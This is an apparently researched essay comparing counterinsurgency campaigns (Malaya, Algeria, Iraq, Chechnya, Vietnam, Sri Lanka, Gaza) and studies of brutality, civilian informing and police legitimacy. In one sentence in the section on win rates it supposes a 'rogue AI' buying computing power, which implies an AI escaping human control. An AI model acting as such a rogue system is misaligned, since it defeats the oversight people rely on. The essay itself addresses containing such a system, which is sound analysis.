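The same system has serious weaknesses. Many rulers cannot trust their conscripts to fight their own people, so they can use only part of the army. Corrupt officials let weapons through to the rebels, and officers chosen for loyalty are often poor commanders. Because criticism is dangerous, armies are slow to learn from mistakes. Repression also leaves people bitter, which makes another revolt likely if the state's grip weakens. Byman's opening example in 2016 was Bashar al-Assad, who was then surviving in Syria against expectations. Rebels drove him from power in December 2024.

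Russia has the most impressive record. Zhukov lists 24 insurgencies and rebellions against Moscow since 1917. Of the 21 with a settled outcome when he wrote, Russia won 18, drew one and lost two (Afghanistan and the first Chechen war). Its success rate was therefore 86 per cent, compared with a world average of 35 per cent. However, the worldwide data include only nine of his cases, and Russia's success rate in those was 75 per cent. Patience rarely decided these wars, since half of Russia's victories took less than two and a half years.

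Zhukov also studied 79 Soviet deportations between 1920 and 1952, each of more than 1,000 people. Eleven failed, meaning that an insurgency continued or broke out again within ten years. Failure was more common when the deportation was a response to an insurgency (5 of 19) than in peacetime (6 of 60). The failed operations moved about 43,000 people on average and the successful ones about 87,000. Zhukov concludes that "repression works, but not in moderation".

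But the number of people deported may not have made the difference. In February 1944, after five months of planning, 119,000 security personnel spent three days loading more than 478,000 Chechens and Ingush onto trains. A government that can do this already controls the territory. Zhukov notes that where Moscow lacked such control, as in Afghanistan, it could not carry out mass deportations. It relied on heavy firepower instead, destroying three-quarters of the centre of Herat and, later, large parts of Grozny, the Chechen capital. He regards this as a sign of weakness, because an army that knew where its enemies were would have less need to flatten whole districts.

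Some of the victories did not last. Chechnya appears four times on Zhukov's list. He counts the defeat of the 1940–44 revolt there as a win, but Russia was at war in Chechnya again fifty years later.

### Regime type and legal restraint

These comparisons sort governments by political system, except for Getmansky's measure of limits on leaders. None of them records whether soldiers and police obeyed the law. Getmansky's measure covers who can stop a leader from acting, but a parliament with that power may still vote for a brutal war.

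Democracies have often fought brutally. Besides the French in Madagascar, Engelhardt mentions torture and abuse by British forces in Kenya, Palestine and Northern Ireland. In Vietnam, accountability to voters made the war worse for civilians, because American commanders relied heavily on firepower to keep American casualties low. This turned villagers against the Americans. Zhukov reports that studies of many countries find only a weak link between democracy and fewer mass killings.

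Autocracies do not always rely on force. Ucko (2016), in *Regimes and Revolt*, describes a Soviet farm programme meant to win over peasants in the western borderlands after the Second World War. Moscow told local communists that police and soldiers alone could not defeat the rebels, but then spoiled the programme by forcing peasants into collective farms. Autocrats also have opponents to worry about, even without free elections. According to Ucko, the cost of fighting insurgents split the ruling elites in El Salvador and South Africa and forced them to reform.

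Ucko adds that democracies and autocracies may want different things, which a table of wins and losses cannot show. An autocrat who has lost half the country but stayed in power may call that success, while a democracy that defeats the rebels by destroying their towns may have failed by its own standards.

Recording what each government did would be more useful. Researchers who follow the *STAC Codebook and updated Bibliography* (2019), which accompanies a counterinsurgency dataset, judge how much a government emphasised each tactic compared with the others. This would distinguish a dictator who negotiates from an elected government that burns villages. It would still not show whether the law restrained either, because a government that wants to detain people without trial can often pass a law allowing it.

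## Does brutality win? Malaya, Algeria and Iraq compared

The British government of Malaya passed laws of this kind in July 1948, a few weeks after communist guerrillas shot three European planters. Over the next twelve years it detained tens of thousands of people without trial, forced about half a million into fenced villages, and defeated the guerrillas. France lost in Algeria, although it tortured prisoners and moved even more villagers than the British had. American forces in Iraq made most of their progress after they began living among civilians and paying former insurgents, but much of that progress disappeared within a few years after they left.

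| | Malaya, 1948–60 | Algeria, 1954–62 | Iraq, 2003–11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government side at its largest | About 40,000 soldiers and over 60,000 police, plus village home guards | Over 400,000 French soldiers, plus Algerian auxiliaries | About 170,000 American soldiers, plus allied and Iraqi forces |
| Insurgents | 5,000–10,000 | About 20,000 regulars inside Algeria in 1958, plus part-timers and units abroad | Perhaps 20,000–30,000 Sunni fighters, plus Shia militias |
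| Deaths on the government side | About 1,900 soldiers and police | About 25,000 French soldiers | About 4,500 Americans and at least 15,000 Iraqi soldiers and police |
| Insurgent deaths | About 6,700 | About 140,000 by the French army's count | About 24,000 in American records for 2004–09 |
| Civilian deaths | About 2,500, with 800 more missing | Uncertain; estimates for all Algerian dead run from about 250,000 to Algeria's official 1.5 million | Over 100,000 documented |
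| Outcome | Guerrillas defeated; independence under their opponents | Independence under the insurgents | Violence fell sharply in 2007–08; Islamic State took Mosul in 2014 |

The armies themselves counted most of the insurgent dead, and some of the people they counted were probably civilians.

### Malaya

The Malayan National Liberation Army wanted a communist state independent of Britain. Most of its fighters were ethnic Chinese, as were 38 per cent of the colony's 4.55 million people. Tin miners and rubber tappers in squatter camps at the edge of the jungle supplied much of the army's food, often under threat.

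The emergency regulations let the government hold suspects without trial, deport them to China, and hang anyone caught with an illegal weapon. From 1949 it could also detain everyone in a settlement that had helped the guerrillas. At first, soldiers used these powers in large sweeps, burning huts and arresting people without knowing who the guerrillas were. In December 1948 a patrol of Scots Guards killed 24 unarmed men at Batang Kali, a village on a rubber estate. Officials said the men had been trying to escape. Several of the guardsmen later swore that this was untrue, but nobody stood trial. In 2015 Britain's Supreme Court ruled that the government did not have to hold an inquiry.

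Lieutenant General Sir Harold Briggs, who took charge of operations in 1950, set out to starve the guerrillas. Under the Briggs Plan, troops moved the squatters into several hundred "New Villages" with barbed wire and police posts. Guards searched villagers on their way to work to stop them taking food out. Shopkeepers had to puncture tins when they sold them so the food would spoil. In some places the authorities cooked all the rice centrally, because cooked rice soon goes off in the heat.

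The villages also got schools and clinics, though some waited years for them. Sir Gerald Templer, who ran the colony from 1952 to 1954, made the phrase "hearts and minds" famous. He also put the town of Tanjong Malim under a 22-hour curfew and cut its rice ration after guerrillas killed twelve people nearby. During these years Britain opened citizenship to many more Chinese residents and promised self-government. Malaya held national elections in 1955 and became independent in 1957.

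Many historians now reject the traditional account, in which Britain failed while it used force indiscriminately and succeeded once it protected villagers and offered them a better future. *Reassessing the ‘Hearts and Minds’ Model of Counter-Insurgency* (2012), an essay from CIPS, a research centre at the University of Ottawa, cites David French and others for the view that British campaigns were very violent and regularly broke the law.

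Hazelton goes further in *The Hearts and Minds Fallacy* (2017), arguing that force had beaten the guerrillas before any reforms could have helped. Captured documents from March 1949 describe the damage resettlement was already doing. The guerrillas' leader, Chin Peng, later dated the start of their decline to 1949–50. By 1952, soldiers had to patrol for 7,000 man-hours to see one guerrilla.

Hazelton's own figures fit a later date better. The guerrillas were still causing an average of 507 incidents a month in 1951, the year they ambushed and killed the British high commissioner, and the number did not fall to 89 until 1954. The big drop followed Briggs's mass resettlement and food controls. By then, as Hazelton acknowledges, the army was also choosing its targets more carefully. This is good evidence that controlling the population worked, but gives little reason to think that burning huts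 or killing villagers helped.

Hazelton also says that Britain made no reforms and that independence mattered little to most Malayans. But it mattered to Malay, Chinese and Indian politicians, whose cooperation she considers essential. Britain could give them independence and leave the communists without their most popular cause.

The British had other advantages. The guerrillas had no foreign backing, most Malays did not support them, and the peninsula was easy to seal off. Even so, Britain suppressed the movement but did not eliminate it. Survivors withdrew to the Thai border, and Chin Peng did not sign a peace agreement until 1989.

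### Algeria

France treated Algeria as part of its territory, and about a million European settlers lived there among some nine million Muslims. The National Liberation Front (FLN) began its revolt in November 1954. In March 1956 the French parliament gave the government special powers to restrict movement and detain people, but torture and murder remained crimes.

In September 1956 the FLN began bombing cafés in Algiers. The following January, the government handed police powers in the city to General Jacques Massu and his paratroopers. They sealed off the Casbah, the old Muslim quarter, listed the occupants of each house, and made residents responsible for reporting strangers. They also tortured prisoners with electric shocks and water to make them name others, whom the paratroopers then arrested. Paul Teitgen, a senior official responsible for the city's police, signed confinement orders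 for about 24,000 people. He calculated that 3,024 of them had disappeared, a figure historians still dispute.

By October 1957 the paratroopers had captured Yacef Saadi, the head of the bomb network, and killed his deputy, and the bombings stopped. It is hard to say how much of this they owed to torture, since they were also searching houses, checking papers and running informers. But breaking the law did not stop them from destroying the network within nine months.

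The methods soon became public. Teitgen resigned, a general asked to give up his command, and the newspaper editor Henri Alleg described his own torture in a book that sold tens of thousands of copies before the government seized it. The scandal strengthened opposition to the war, but the war continued. From 1959, French offensives broke up most of the FLN's larger units inside Algeria, while fortified borders kept out most reinforcements. The army also forced about two million villagers into camps, roughly four times as many as the British had resettled in Malaya.

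None of this produced a government that most Algerians would accept. Muslims increasingly wanted independence, while most settlers and many officers rejected it. In May 1958 settlers and officers revolted in Algiers and brought down the government in Paris, and Charles de Gaulle returned to power. In December 1960 huge crowds demonstrated for the FLN in Algiers, where the paratroopers had broken its network three years earlier. De Gaulle opened negotiations, survived an attempted coup by four generals, and accepted independence in 1962. Most of the settlers fled, and Algerians killed many thousands of their countrymen who had served with the French.

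Britain had an easier political problem in Malaya because it was prepared to leave and had local allies who could win an election. France coerced far more people in Algeria but had no such allies to hand the country to.

### Iraq

American soldiers were bound by the Geneva Conventions in Iraq, but few had trained for counterinsurgency. As attacks increased in the summer of 2003, units raided villages at night and took away many men. Military intelligence officers told the Red Cross that between 70 and 90 per cent of the prisoners were being held by mistake.

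Many detainees went to Abu Ghraib prison, west of Baghdad, where guards beat, stripped, sexually humiliated and photographed prisoners. American television broadcast the pictures in April 2004. Unlike detention without trial in Malaya, this abuse was illegal, and courts martial convicted eleven soldiers. Insurgents used the photographs as propaganda, but nobody knows how many recruits the photographs attracted. The insurgency was already growing for other reasons, including the American decision to dissolve the Iraqi army.

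By late 2006 Sunni and Shia Iraqis were also killing one another in large numbers. In January 2007 President Bush announced the "surge", which sent about 30,000 more soldiers to Iraq. The new commander, General David Petraeus, moved troops out of large bases into small neighbourhood posts, had them patrol on foot, and made protecting civilians their main task. Monthly American deaths fell from 126 in May 2007 to 23 in December, and monthly civilian deaths from over 1,700 to about 500.

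Meanwhile, Sunni tribes and many insurgents were turning against al-Qaida in Iraq, the most extreme Sunni group. This "Awakening" began around Ramadi in autumn 2006. By the end of 2007 about 100,000 "Sons of Iraq", many of them former insurgents, were working with the Americans under contract.

Biddle, Friedman and Shapiro (2012), in *Testing the Surge*, tried to separate the effects of the surge from those of the Awakening. They also considered whether the killing stopped because Sunnis and Shia had already driven each other out of mixed neighbourhoods, but found little support for this in the pattern of violence.

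The study used 193,264 military records of violent incidents and interviews with 70 officers who had served in Iraq. It compared trends in violence in 38 areas during the three months before and after the first Sons of Iraq appeared. Incidents fell each month by an average of 2.5 percent of the area's peak before the Sons of Iraq appeared and 5.8 percent afterwards. The decline was faster afterwards in 24 of the 38 areas. The surge alone might explain the decline if violence fell no faster afterwards, but only three areas clearly supported that explanation. At the earlier rate, violence would have been no lower when the surge ended in July 2008 than in mid-2006.

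But the Awakening probably needed the surge as well. Sunni groups had tried to break with al-Qaida four times before and failed each time, in at least three cases mainly because they could not withstand its reprisals. In 2007, American soldiers were living close enough to protect them. Biddle and colleagues conclude that violence fell so quickly because the surge and the Awakening reinforced each other.

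In half of the 38 areas, violence was still rising when the Sons of Iraq appeared, and it fell in all of them afterwards. Violence might have fallen in some of these areas anyway, since it cannot rise forever. The result held for periods from one to twelve months, which makes coincidence less likely, but the test did not compare these areas with similar ones without Sons of Iraq.

In *Revisiting the 2007 Surge in Iraq*, Minkov and Tikuisis found that violence had generally peaked before the surge, so other causes may have started the decline. Civilian deaths fit this timing, as they were higher in the second half of 2006 than in May 2007, but American deaths did not peak until May 2007.

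The campaign of 2007 was harsh. American forces held about 26,000 prisoners late that year, more than ever before. But former insurgents now told them who the remaining fighters were and where they hid. This let them use more selective violence, aimed at particular people for what they had done. The early sweeps had failed partly because soldiers lacked such information.

The settlement with the Sunnis did not last. The Iraqi government gave permanent jobs to only some of the Sons of Iraq. After the Americans left in December 2011, it pursued Sunni politicians, and its forces killed Sunni protesters. In June 2014, Islamic State, the successor to al-Qaida in Iraq, captured Mosul, one of the country's largest cities.

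### Shelled villages and bombed hamlets

Malaya, Algeria and Iraq differed in too many ways for a comparison to isolate the effect of brutality. Researchers have learned more by comparing places within a single war. They have mostly studied indiscriminate violence, meaning violence against people because of where they live or who they are, regardless of what they have done.

Most scholars expected such violence to backfire. People who lose relatives may join the insurgents for revenge, and Lyall and Wilson noted that others may join for safety. Lyall (2009), in *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?*, pointed out that much of the evidence came from people who had joined. It leaves out people who considered joining but were too frightened.

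Lyall compared Chechen villages that Russian artillery shelled between 2000 and 2005 with similar villages that it did not shell. Shelling reduced later insurgent attacks by 24 per cent relative to the unshelled villages. Deadlier or more destructive shelling did not provoke more attacks either. The estimate compares the change in attacks in each shelled village with the change in its match. For example, if attacks fell from ten to seven in a shelled village and from ten to nine in its match, the estimated effect of the shelling would be two fewer attacks.

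Lyall suggests that heavy shelling can drive away the people who feed, fund and join the insurgents. After lighter shelling, those who stay may blame the insurgents for drawing fire and ask them to leave.

A drop in attacks around a shelled village does not show that shelling won the war in Chechnya, because Russia also had a large garrison there and put a former separatist, Akhmad Kadyrov, in charge. Many rebels changed sides and joined the Kadyrov family's militia, much as Iraqi insurgents joined the Sons of Iraq.

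Zhukov (2023) extends his earlier conclusion about Soviet deportations, that repression fails in moderation. He argues that repression provokes more rebellion until it passes a threshold, above which the government destroys the rebels' strength faster than they can rebuild it and civilians come to see supporting the rebels as the more dangerous choice. According to Inkstick's *A Desert Called Peace, Part II*, Zhukov tested this on 35,130 incidents of government violence and 9,451 of rebel violence in Chechnya between 2000 and 2012, and then on data from 71 other countries. The threshold is much easier to find in data after a war than during one.

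Research on Vietnam suggests the opposite. In *Aerial Bombing and Counterinsurgency in the Vietnam War*, Kocher, Pepinsky and Kalyvas (2011) tracked who controlled individual South Vietnamese hamlets over time and found that bombing shifted control towards the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents. But American aircraft may have bombed hamlets that the government was already losing, so the bombing may not have caused the shift.

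The economists Dell and Querubin avoided this problem. The Americans graded hamlets with an algorithm that rounded its scores, and planners used the grades to target air strikes. Two almost identical hamlets could get different grades if, for example, one scored 2.49 and the other 2.51, and the one with the worse grade was more likely to be bombed. By comparing such hamlets, they found that bombing increased the insurgents' military and political activity and weakened local government. They also compared places on either side of a boundary between two military regions. The side where commanders relied on overwhelming firepower had more insurgent attacks and worse attitudes to the Americans than the side where commanders put more effort into winning people over.

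The studies may disagree partly because they measured different things. Insurgents have little need to attack a village they already control, so a fall in attacks can mean that they have won there. This cannot be the only reason, because Dell and Querubin found increases in both military and political activity. Another likely reason is that the Viet Cong could replace their losses with men and weapons from North Vietnam, while the Chechen rebels had no comparable supply. On Zhukov's account, this difference would put the threshold much higher in Vietnam.

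### Win rates and deals with elites

RAND's *Paths to Victory* (2013) covers 71 insurgencies that ended between 1944 and 2010. Its main comparisons exclude one case with an unclear result and eleven in which the researchers thought the end of colonialism or apartheid had decided the outcome. In the remaining 59, governments that concentrated on destroying the insurgents won 32 per cent of 44 wars, while those that gave at least as much attention to why people were fighting won 73 per cent of 15. Governments that combined escalating repression with collective punishment lost 23 of 33 wars.

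These percentages imply 25 government victories, but another table in the same study counts 28. The discrepancy does not change the ranking, because even if all three missing victories belonged to the force-first group, its success rate would be only 39 per cent.

The choice of cases is harder to defend. Algeria is excluded because history was supposedly against the French, while Malaya, another colony that became independent, is included as a victory. Governments may also turn to brutality because they are already losing, which would make brutality look less effective than it is.

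The researchers also scored each government by subtracting the number of bad practices it used from the number of good ones, using a list of 15 good and 11 bad. Every government with a positive score won, and every one with a negative score lost. The result is less impressive than it sounds, because the good practices include establishing and expanding secure areas and making people there feel safe. A government that has done these things is already well on the way to winning.

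RAND also found that cutting off the insurgents' recruits, money, weapons and supplies mattered more than popularity, which partly supports Hazelton. Governments won 12 of the 14 wars in which they reduced these resources even though the insurgents remained popular. They lost all three in which they had majority support but could not interrupt the insurgents' supplies. Food control in Malaya fits this pattern, but whether cutting off supplies requires brutality depends on who provides them. The British had to fence in half a million people because the guerrillas' food came from ordinary households. Cutting off a rogue AI that bought its computing power from a few large companies might take much less coercion.

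Hazelton argues that governments win by controlling civilians through force, wearing down the insurgents, and making deals with powerful rivals such as warlords and traditional rulers. These rivals can provide fighters and inside knowledge of the insurgency. Government leaders give up much less by paying them, appointing them to official posts or ignoring their crimes than by redistributing land or holding fair elections.

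Hazelton tested this on campaigns that American officers and others had held up as models of good government, which made them hard cases for her theory. Besides Malaya, she looked at Dhofar, a region of Oman where British officers led the sultan's forces against rebels from 1965 to 1975. The army cut the rebels off from civilians by force, recruited local leaders, and won without political reform. In El Salvador, the American-backed government cleared whole rural areas but did not separate the guerrillas from their supporters or win over rival elites. It survived, but had to make peace with the guerrillas in 1992.

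Hazelton sets the opposing theory a standard that few wars could meet. To count as good government, a campaign must bring reforms that benefit everyone, do so before the insurgents are beaten, and avoid harming civilians even when this hinders the military effort. She classes irregular supplies of food and medical care as favours to selected groups, and she counts a campaign as coercive if it became more careful but still harmed civilians. Her cases can show that governments have won without ideal behaviour, but not that limited restraint was useless.

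Hazelton also chose only campaigns that the government survived, so she cannot tell whether coercion and elite deals were less common in defeats. The French in Algeria resettled civilians by force, wore down the guerrillas and recruited Algerian notables and soldiers, but still had to leave.

### Where brutality has worked

Brutality has the best record where a government already controls the ground and the insurgents cannot escape or replace their losses. A government with those advantages might have won with less violence. Supporters of harsh methods most often cite Sri Lanka's 2009 victory over the Tamil Tigers.

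The Tigers had fought for a separate Tamil state since the 1980s. Earlier governments had shelled Tamil areas and made thousands of people disappear without defeating the Tigers. The government that took office in 2005 greatly enlarged the army, and its navy sank the ships that brought the Tigers' weapons. It also had the help of Colonel Karuna, the Tigers' eastern commander, who had defected with his followers. These changes explain the victory better than brutality does, because earlier governments had been brutal too.

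In early 2009 the army trapped the last Tigers on a strip of coast with some 300,000 civilians. It shelled hospitals and zones where it had told civilians to shelter, while the Tigers shot people who tried to leave. The army killed the Tigers' leader in May, and the insurgency has not returned. A United Nations panel later cited credible estimates that as many as 40,000 civilians had died in the final months, a figure the government disputed. Sri Lanka held most of the survivors in camps, lost trade preferences in the European Union for several years, and still faces international investigations into war crimes.

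Israel's war against Hamas in Gaza shows that surrounding an enemy and using enormous force may not be enough. Cohen (2026) writes in *How Israel's War in Gaza (Partially) Rehabilitated Counterinsurgency Theory* that Israel planned to clear Hamas fighters out of each area and then withdraw. Hamas returned, and Israeli troops had to launch three large operations in some of the same places. Cohen estimates that in two years Israeli troops killed more than 20,000 Hamas operatives and destroyed about 90 per cent of the group's rockets. Gaza's health ministry has counted more than 70,000 Palestinian deaths, without separating fighters from civilians.

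Israel had no agreed plan for who would replace Hamas in governing Gaza, and in February 2026 Hamas still dominated the half of the territory that Israeli troops did not occupy. The war also damaged Israel's standing with the countries it relies on. In the United States, for example, the share of Republicans under 50 with a negative view of Israel rose from 35 per cent in 2022 to 50 per cent in 2025. Cohen thinks some of this backlash was unavoidable, but that more effort to protect and provide for civilians might have reduced it. He warns that if Israel loses American military support or European trade as a result, its victory may eventually look like a defeat.

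## Why do civilians give information to one side rather than the other?

A regular army can usually destroy any guerrilla unit it finds, so guerrillas wear ordinary clothes, live in villages and hide their weapons. The fighters, and the spies and agents of both sides, hide among civilians, which Kalyvas (2006), in *The Logic of Violence*, calls the identification problem. The American army's counterinsurgency manual compares soldiers without good intelligence to "blind boxers" who waste their energy and may hurt bystanders.

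Civilians often know who the insurgents are. In 2006 a Shia sheikh in the Iraqi town of Tal Afar told Sunni colleagues on the city council that insurgents did not pop up from the ground, and that "some of you know who they are". Berman, Shapiro and Felter (2011), in *Can Hearts and Minds Be Bought?*, quote him to illustrate their view that information decides this kind of war. For this to hold, they say, some civilians must know what the insurgents are doing, and the government must be strong enough to stop an attack it hears about. Iraq met both conditions once American troops were there, but many African governments fighting rebels in the countryside could do little with a tip.

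### Kalyvas on control

Kalyvas argues that civilians cooperate mainly with whoever controls the place where they live, regardless of which side they prefer. A farmer whose village has an army post and no guerrillas nearby will probably help the army even if he despises the government, because he has no alternative. A review of his book in *Strategic Studies Quarterly* highlights Kalyvas's warning that outsiders may mistake such cooperation for legitimacy, the belief that an authority is entitled to be obeyed.

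The theory also predicts that denunciations, and the selective killings that follow them, will be most common where one side is dominant but its rival still has some supporters. Where one side has complete control, there are few people to denounce because its enemies have mostly fled or gone quiet. People also stay silent where control is evenly split, because neither side can protect an informer from the other. Kalyvas tested this on villages in the Argolid, a region of southern Greece, in 1943–44, when German occupiers and their Greek allies were fighting a communist-led resistance. The killings broadly fitted the prediction, and the evenly contested villages were surprisingly peaceful.

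Like Lyall and Wilson, Kalyvas thinks indiscriminate violence often backfires because obeying no longer keeps civilians safe. In *The Paradox of Terrorism in Civil War*, he argues that armies use it anyway because it takes far fewer resources than selective violence, which requires a network of informers.

However, the effects of control and information are hard to separate. An army that controls a village gets more tips, but tips also let an army arrest the guerrillas and take control. If control alone determined who gets information, an army would gain little by treating civilians well. Berman and colleagues treat civilians as having more choice about whether to share information.

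### A model with three players

Their model, which they adapted from one about street gangs, has three players. The rebels choose how much violence, v, to attempt against the government. At the same time, the government chooses how many services to provide, g, and how much effort, m, to put into patrols and raids. The community sees what both have done and decides how much information to share, i, from nothing (0) to everything it knows (1). Chance then settles who controls the area. The probability that the government does is:

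h(m) × i

Here h(m) is a number between 0 and 1 that rises with the government's effort. The government needs both information and effort to gain control, so sending more soldiers cannot make up for having no information.

If the government gains control, the community has its ordinary income, c, plus the services, minus n, a measure of how much it would rather have the rebels in charge. If the rebels keep control, the community gets no services and suffers from the violence, for instance when people are caught in crossfire. It therefore compares c + g − n with c − v, and shares what it knows if:

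g + v > n

Income does not affect the choice because people have it either way. In an invented example, a villager has an income of 10, values the government's services at 3, and has a preference of 5 for the rebels.

| | Rebels attack often (v = 4) | Rebels attack rarely (v = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Life under the government | 10 + 3 − 5 = 8 | 10 + 3 − 5 = 8 |
| Life under the rebels | 10 − 4 = 6 | 10 − 1 = 9 |
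| Her choice | Informs | Keeps quiet |

A civilian who dislikes the government informs on the rebels when their attacks make life under them worse than life under the government, even if her opinion of the government hasn't changed.

The rebels do not know exactly how much a community favours them, so they have to guess how much violence it will put up with. Suppose that this favour, n, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, and that a government with full information gains control 60 per cent of the time. If services are worth 3 and the rebels choose violence of 4, there is a 70 per cent chance that people inform and a 42 per cent chance that the government takes control. The rebels can then expect to do damage of 4 × 0.58 = 2.32. Raising violence to 5 would increase this to 2.60, a gain of 0.28. If services were worth 5, the same increase in violence would gain the rebels only 0.16,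 because people would be more likely to inform. Attacks also use up men and explosives. If the extra losses from raising violence to 5 were worth 0.2, the rebels would raise it if services were worth 3 but not if they were worth 5.

So even a government that cares nothing for these civilians has a reason to provide them with services. It also has a reason not to kill them. In extensions of the model, government killings of civilians and fear of rebel reprisals both have the same effect as raising n. If soldiers killed the villager's cousin and her n rose from 5 to 8, life under the government would be worth 5, and she would keep quiet even when the rebels attacked often.

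The prediction about services depends on the government being able to withhold at least some of them from places the rebels control. It can withdraw a clinic's staff but can hardly withdraw a road. In a 2010 survey of 210 officers and officials who could approve such projects in Afghanistan, 61 per cent said they would halt one if local support for the insurgents grew.

### Small projects in Iraq

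Berman and colleagues tested the model on about $3.1 billion of American spending in Iraq, mostly from a fund that let military commanders pay for small local projects. They compared spending with attacks on Iraqi forces and the American-led Coalition in each of the country's 104 districts, for each half-year from 2004 to 2008. Districts that received more money had more attacks, probably because commanders spent it where the fighting was worst. Within a district, though, attacks tended to fall when spending rose.

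This effect appeared only from 2007. In 2007–08, each extra dollar per resident was associated with 1.59 fewer attacks per 100,000 people over six months, against a five-year average of 58.6. For projects of up to $50,000, the associated fall per dollar was almost six times as large as for the programme as a whole. Officers needed less approval from above for these projects, so they could more easily pay for what local people wanted. Berman and colleagues found little evidence that other reconstruction spending, which was far larger, reduced violence.

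But 2007 was also the year of the troop surge, and the Sunni Awakening was spreading. Berman and colleagues allowed for separate trends in Sunni areas and in each district, and used spending on large projects as a proxy for troop numbers, which they could not measure directly. They also had no record of whether civilians had given information, so the money might have reduced violence in some other way.

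### Whom civilians blame

In *Who Takes the Blame?* (2012), Condra and Shapiro studied what happened after each side killed civilians by accident or carelessness. They combined the military's records of attacks with 59,245 civilian deaths documented by the organisation Iraq Body Count. Whether a stray bullet kills somebody depends partly on who happens to be in its path. Their method therefore relies on some of the week-to-week variation in deaths being close to random, once local trends in the fighting are taken into account.

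Attacks on Coalition and Iraqi forces rose in the week after the Coalition killed civilians, and fell in the week after insurgents did. By one method, a typical incident in which the Coalition killed two people led to about 0.9 extra attacks the following week in an average-sized district. Another method in the same article gave an effect per death about sixty times smaller, so the direction of the effect is much better established than its size. Killings by insurgents had a small effect by both methods, and in one of them the effect could have been due to chance. Sunni areas, where the insurgency was most popular, showed no clear reaction against the insurgents.

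The pattern came from shootings and roadside bombs, which neighbours have a good chance of seeing someone prepare. That suggests information was the reason. But an earlier working paper, *The Effect of Civilian Casualties in Afghanistan and Iraq* (Condra, Felter and colleagues, 2010), found that in Afghanistan violence rose over months, not weeks, after foreign troops killed civilians. Condra and colleagues took this as evidence of revenge and recruitment, and against the information explanation. They found no similar reaction in Iraq.

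Counts of tips would be the best test, but armies normally keep them secret. Shaver and Shapiro (2021), in *The Effect of Civilian Casualties on Wartime Informing*, obtained weekly totals for 13 Iraqi provinces over 60 weeks in 2007–08. Each civilian killed by insurgents led to about 0.2 more tips the next week. Each civilian killed by the Coalition led to about 0.64 fewer, though this result was statistically significant only when they gave some provinces more weight than others. In weeks when insurgents killed civilians, the median number killed was four, which would produce about one extra tip, or about 5 per cent of the weekly average, though a single tip could lead to a large weapons cache or a senior insurgent.

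If people do react more strongly to the government's killings, risk may be part of the reason. Someone angry with the government can safely punish it by withholding information, but punishing the insurgents means phoning in a tip. In a 2016 version of the paper, Shaver and Shapiro report that insurgents checked call records at roadblocks and would almost certainly have tortured and killed any informer they caught. Iraq's tip lines received more than 5,000 calls a day, but three-quarters of them were harassment or death threats.

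*Civilian Harm, Wartime Informing, and Counterinsurgent Operations* (Wright, Condra and colleagues, 2025) uses military records of 97,006 pieces of intelligence in Afghanistan, including hotline calls, conversations with soldiers and reports from regular sources. A one-standard-deviation increase in insurgent attacks that hurt civilians raised the number of tips the next week by 12 per cent. More tips led to more arrests and more bombs found, including about one extra roadside bomb for every 12 tips about bombs. Tips did not rise after mortar and rocket fire, perhaps because those under attack often cannot see who fired.

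Wright and colleagues could not get records of civilians harmed by government or foreign forces, so they used surveys of 86,524 Afghans. People who thought the government did too little to avoid harming civilians were about 9 percentage points less likely to say they would very probably report a roadside bomb. People who thought the insurgents did too little were 11 points more likely to say they would.

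Jason Lyall, Graeme Blair and Kosuke Imai found a less even reaction in *Explaining Support for Combatants during Wartime* (2013). They surveyed 2,754 men in 204 villages in five mainly Pashtun provinces, where the Taliban were strongest. Asking people directly whether they supported the Taliban would have been dangerous and probably useless, so the interviewers asked about policies such as prison reform. They told some respondents that the Taliban backed the policy, others that the foreign forces did, and the rest nothing about who backed it. Higher approval among those told that the Taliban backed a policy indicated support for the Taliban.

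Lyall, Blair and Imai found that villagers harmed by foreign troops supported those troops less and the Taliban more. Harm by the Taliban reduced support for the Taliban only slightly and did not raise support for the foreigners. They attributed this to group loyalty, since people make excuses for their own side that they would not make for outsiders. The larger surveys may have had different results because they covered the whole country, or because the questions differed. A villager can report a bomb on the road his children use without supporting the foreigners who remove it. Either way, a defender seen as an outsider cannot count on its enemy's brutality to win people over.

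### Making it safer to inform

Mobile phones make it easier to report an insurgent without being seen, but they also help insurgents coordinate attacks and set off bombs. In Iraq, insurgents threatened phone companies that were slow to put up masts. The Taliban attacked masts and ordered companies to switch them off at night. Shapiro and Siegel suggest in *Coordination and security* that these opposite policies reflect the two competing effects.

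In Iraq the benefit to the government was larger. Shapiro and Weidmann (2015), in *Is the Phone Mightier Than the Sword?*, studied more than 2,400 phone towers that went up between 2004 and 2009, each costing between $50,000 and $200,000. Around towers that brought a signal to places that had none, attacks fell by about 40 per cent of the average level there. Attacks did not fall around towers that only added capacity where phones already worked, as they should have if both kinds had gone up just as local violence was declining anyway.

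American forces could also listen in on calls, which might explain the drop in attacks. Shapiro and Weidmann argue that eavesdropping mainly helps catch leaders who operate over a wide area, so it should reduce attacks across a district but not specifically around a new tower. Attacks fell at both levels, which suggests that local people were passing on what they saw.

Something similar happened in Afghanistan. *Mobile phone access and insurgent violence* compares one-kilometre squares of land that just received a phone signal with squares where hills just blocked it. Coverage cut the chance of an attack by 2 percentage points, even in areas whose people favoured the insurgents. The effect was larger near towns and main roads and in the morning, where and when somebody was more likely to be watching.

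A study of Africa by Jan Pierskalla and Florian Hollenbach found the opposite, that armed conflict increased after phone coverage arrived. Shapiro and Weidmann suggest that many African governments could not act on the information. They also note that journalists hear about more attacks where people have phones, so some of the increase may not be real.

### Fair treatment by the police

Police have an identification problem too. Burglars look like everybody else, so detectives depend on victims and witnesses. In Berman and colleagues' model, people inform when they expect to gain by it. The psychologist Tom Tyler has argued since the 1980s that people help the police mainly when they regard them as legitimate. He argues that legitimacy depends on fair procedure, meaning that officers listen, apply the rules evenly, explain themselves and show respect.

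For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), Tyler interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago and questioned 804 of them again a year later. Their view of the police and courts depended more on how fairly they had been treated than on whether they had got the result they wanted. In later surveys in New York, Tyler and Jason Sunshine found that people who saw the police as legitimate were more willing to report crimes and suspects. If Tyler is right, police can earn cooperation by treating people fairly, even when they have nothing else to offer.

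Terrorism is a hard test for this theory, since frightened people might care more about results than fair treatment. Tyler, Stephen Schulhofer and Aziz Huq interviewed 300 Muslim Americans in and around New York in 2009 for *Legitimacy and Deterrence Effects in Counterterrorism Policing* (2010). Respondents who thought the police made and applied counterterrorism policy fairly were more willing to work with them and to report signs of a plot. Perceived fairness predicted this willingness better than beliefs about how effective the police were against terrorism.

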